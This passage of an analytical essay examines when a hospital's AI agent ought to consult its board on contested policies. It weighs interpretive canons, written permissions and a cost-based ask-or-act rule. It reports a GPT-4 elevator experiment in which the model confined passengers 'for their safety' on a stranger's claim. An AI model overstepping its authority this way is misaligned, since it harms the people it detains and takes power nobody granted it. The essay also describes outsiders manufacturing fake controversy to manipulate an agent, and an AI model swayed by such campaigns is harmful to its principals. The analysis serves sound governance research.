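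The agent should therefore leave the policy unchanged, although this gives five directors what they want without a majority. A board that dislikes this result can decide in advance who breaks a tie.

Outsiders may also try to create a controversy to stop the agent. Desai and Riedl describe a person hostile to the American government who has software write 100,000 false posts about Donald Trump and 100,000 about Nancy Pelosi, all apparently from different people, to simulate growing public support. An opponent of vaccine requirements could make a hospital's plans look controversial in the same way.

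A fake controversy would achieve less here than a public campaign can against a government agency in court. If the agent only has to ask, the controversy takes up a few minutes of the board's time, and the board then decides as it would have anyway. The campaign succeeds if the board is too slow or too divided to answer. It may also succeed if the directors see so many questions about invented quarrels that they stop reading them.

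### Canons of interpretation for AI

Judges use rules of thumb called canons to interpret statutes, and the major questions doctrine is arguably one of them. Kolt thinks telling AI agents to avoid illegal conduct is helpful, but that they will probably also need "more subtle interpretive rules."

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing judges' methods of interpretation. It begins with an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. A couple then got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety, releasing them only after being told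 in a further prompt that time had passed. It had interpreted a broad phrase about harm as giving it the power to confine people, and had used that power on the word of a stranger.

In the main experiments, five open-source models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The researchers then added one of twelve interpretive strategies to the prompt. One was a narrow reading modeled on textualism, another was a broad reading modeled on purposivism, and the rest came from more specific canons.

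By default, all five models leaned toward broad readings. Their judgments were furthest from restrictive strategies such as the omitted-case canon, under which a judge does not supply what a text leaves out. That canon closely resembles a requirement for explicit instruction, so a developer who wants agents to wait for explicit instructions may be working against the models' default tendency.

The inference is shaky, though, because these models were judging other responses, not deciding how far their own instructions went. The same leaning might also lead a hospital agent to read "keep absences low" broadly, which would give it more power, but also to read "stay within the law" broadly, which would give it less.

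Prescribing a strategy usually made the models more consistent. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no strategy to follow. But He and colleagues acknowledge that not every strategy helped, and only a few made the models more consistent on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since five models can agree on a reading the board never intended.

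The way they measured disagreement may be more useful to the hospital than the canons. They used entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they are evenly split:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y. With five models answering yes or no, and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two. An agent could ask five models whether "keep absences low" covers a flu vaccine requirement and consult the board if D is high. He and colleagues did not test this use, but its advantage would be that it measures how unclear the board's words are, regardless of public controversy.

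They also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute through regulations. The hospital's board could do this itself by adding a sentence about medical requirements to its instruction.

Other writers would rely less on interpretation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary language is a poor way to control access. "Handle my travel" does not set a spending limit or settle whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The paper proposes a software layer that turns the user's wishes into enforceable permissions, with named resources, permitted operations, limits and approval requirements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly offers a method of documenting authority, meant to address many of the concerns that lawyers now handle through implied authority.

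Another proposal, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), defines an agent's mandate as a record of what the principal has authorized, which the principal can revoke. The mandate covers goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The hospital's instruction contains only a goal and one constraint, so the agent has to guess the rest.

Written permissions work well for anything the board can list in advance. Software can hold back every rule that affects pay until the medical director approves it, even if the model has misread its instructions. But it cannot easily hold back everything controversial, because a dispute may start after the board sets the permissions, and someone or something has to notice it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also describes the existing frameworks for this kind of delegation as early research.

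All of these proposals concern how clear an instruction is or how much it permits. None of them needs a test for public controversy.

### Three rules on the same facts

A developer who did want a rule about controversy could choose among at least three:

- **Always ask:** the agent asks whenever the action is contested.
- **Ask if serious:** the agent asks when the action is contested and also consequential or hard to reverse.
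- **Weigh it:** the agent treats controversy as one reason to doubt that the principal would approve, and asks when the doubt is large enough for the stakes.

The last rule needs a way of deciding how much doubt is enough. A simple version is that the agent should ask when

chance that the board objects × cost of acting against its wishes > cost of asking

Suppose asking the board costs $1,000 in directors' time and delay. If the agent adopts the flu requirement without asking and the board objects, correcting the mistake costs $10,000. If the chance that the board objects is more than 10 percent, the agent should ask first.

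In a harsher version, staff who refuse the vaccine lose their pay instead of having to wear a mask. Resignations, back pay and legal fees might bring the cost of a mistake to $500,000. The agent should then ask for explicit instruction if the chance of an objection is above 0.2 percent.

In the table, the assumed chance of an objection is 2 percent when nobody is arguing and 20 percent when there is a national quarrel and the board's views are unknown. It is 3 percent when there is a quarrel but the board has campaigned publicly for flu vaccination, and 70 percent when the board voted the requirement down last year. The dollar figures are the expected cost of acting without asking.

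| Version of the case | Always ask | Ask if serious | Weigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, no quarrel | Act | Act | Act ($200) |
| Masks, national quarrel, board's views unknown | Ask | Act | Ask ($2,000) |
| Masks, national quarrel, board has campaigned for vaccination | Ask | Act | Act ($300) |
| Masks, no quarrel, board voted it down | Act, unless a split board counts as controversy | Act | Ask ($7,000) |
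| Loss of pay, no quarrel | Act | Act | Ask ($10,000) |
| Loss of pay, national quarrel, board's views unknown | Ask | Ask | Ask ($100,000) |

The first rule is simple to state, and it protects the board when the agent cannot guess its wishes. Its main drawback is the number of questions. If 40 of the agent's decisions in a year touch on something contested, such as holidays, prayer rooms or the languages staff may speak, asking about all of them costs $40,000. At $10,000 for each mistake, asking is worthwhile only if the board would have objected to more than four of those decisions. The rule is also the easiest for outsiders to exploit, because they can trigger it with a noisy enough campaign.

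Asking only about serious actions produces fewer questions and is harder to exploit, since loud objections don't make a mask rule harder to withdraw. But the agent will sometimes adopt a minor policy that embarrasses its board. The developer also has to count damage to reputation as a consequence, because people will remember which side the hospital took in a public statement even if the agent deletes it a minute later.

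Both rules would wrongly let the agent stop people's pay when nobody is arguing about it yet, because under both the agent asks only if there is controversy. They can also miss last year's vote, though any sensible agent would respect that vote simply because the board said no. Developers' existing rules on side effects and unclear wishes might cover these cases. But if those rules already make the agent ask before every serious action, another rule for actions that are both serious and contested adds nothing.

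Weighing controversy as one reason for doubt fits section 2.02 best because it keeps the agent focused on what its own principal wants. It also resembles an idea Kolt takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, of training "humble" agents that are uncertain about their principals' goals and so more likely to ask.

The drawback is that the decision depends on the agent's estimates. If it puts the chance of an objection at 3 percent when it is really 20 percent, it will adopt the mask version without asking, at an average cost of $2,000 instead of $1,000. The same error makes no difference in the version where staff lose pay, because the agent should ask there even at 3 percent. Underestimating the chance of an objection is therefore most likely to cause trouble where mistakes cost little, unless the agent also underestimates that cost. A board would have trouble catching either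 error, because it can see that the agent did not ask but not whether its estimate was reasonable.

On these figures, the national controversy changes the right decision only in the version with masks, where it raises the chance of an objection from 2 to 20 percent. When the rule affects pay, the agent should ask whether or not there is a controversy. The hospital could therefore write the agent's permissions so that any rule affecting pay needs the medical director's approval, and let the agent weigh controversy in smaller decisions.
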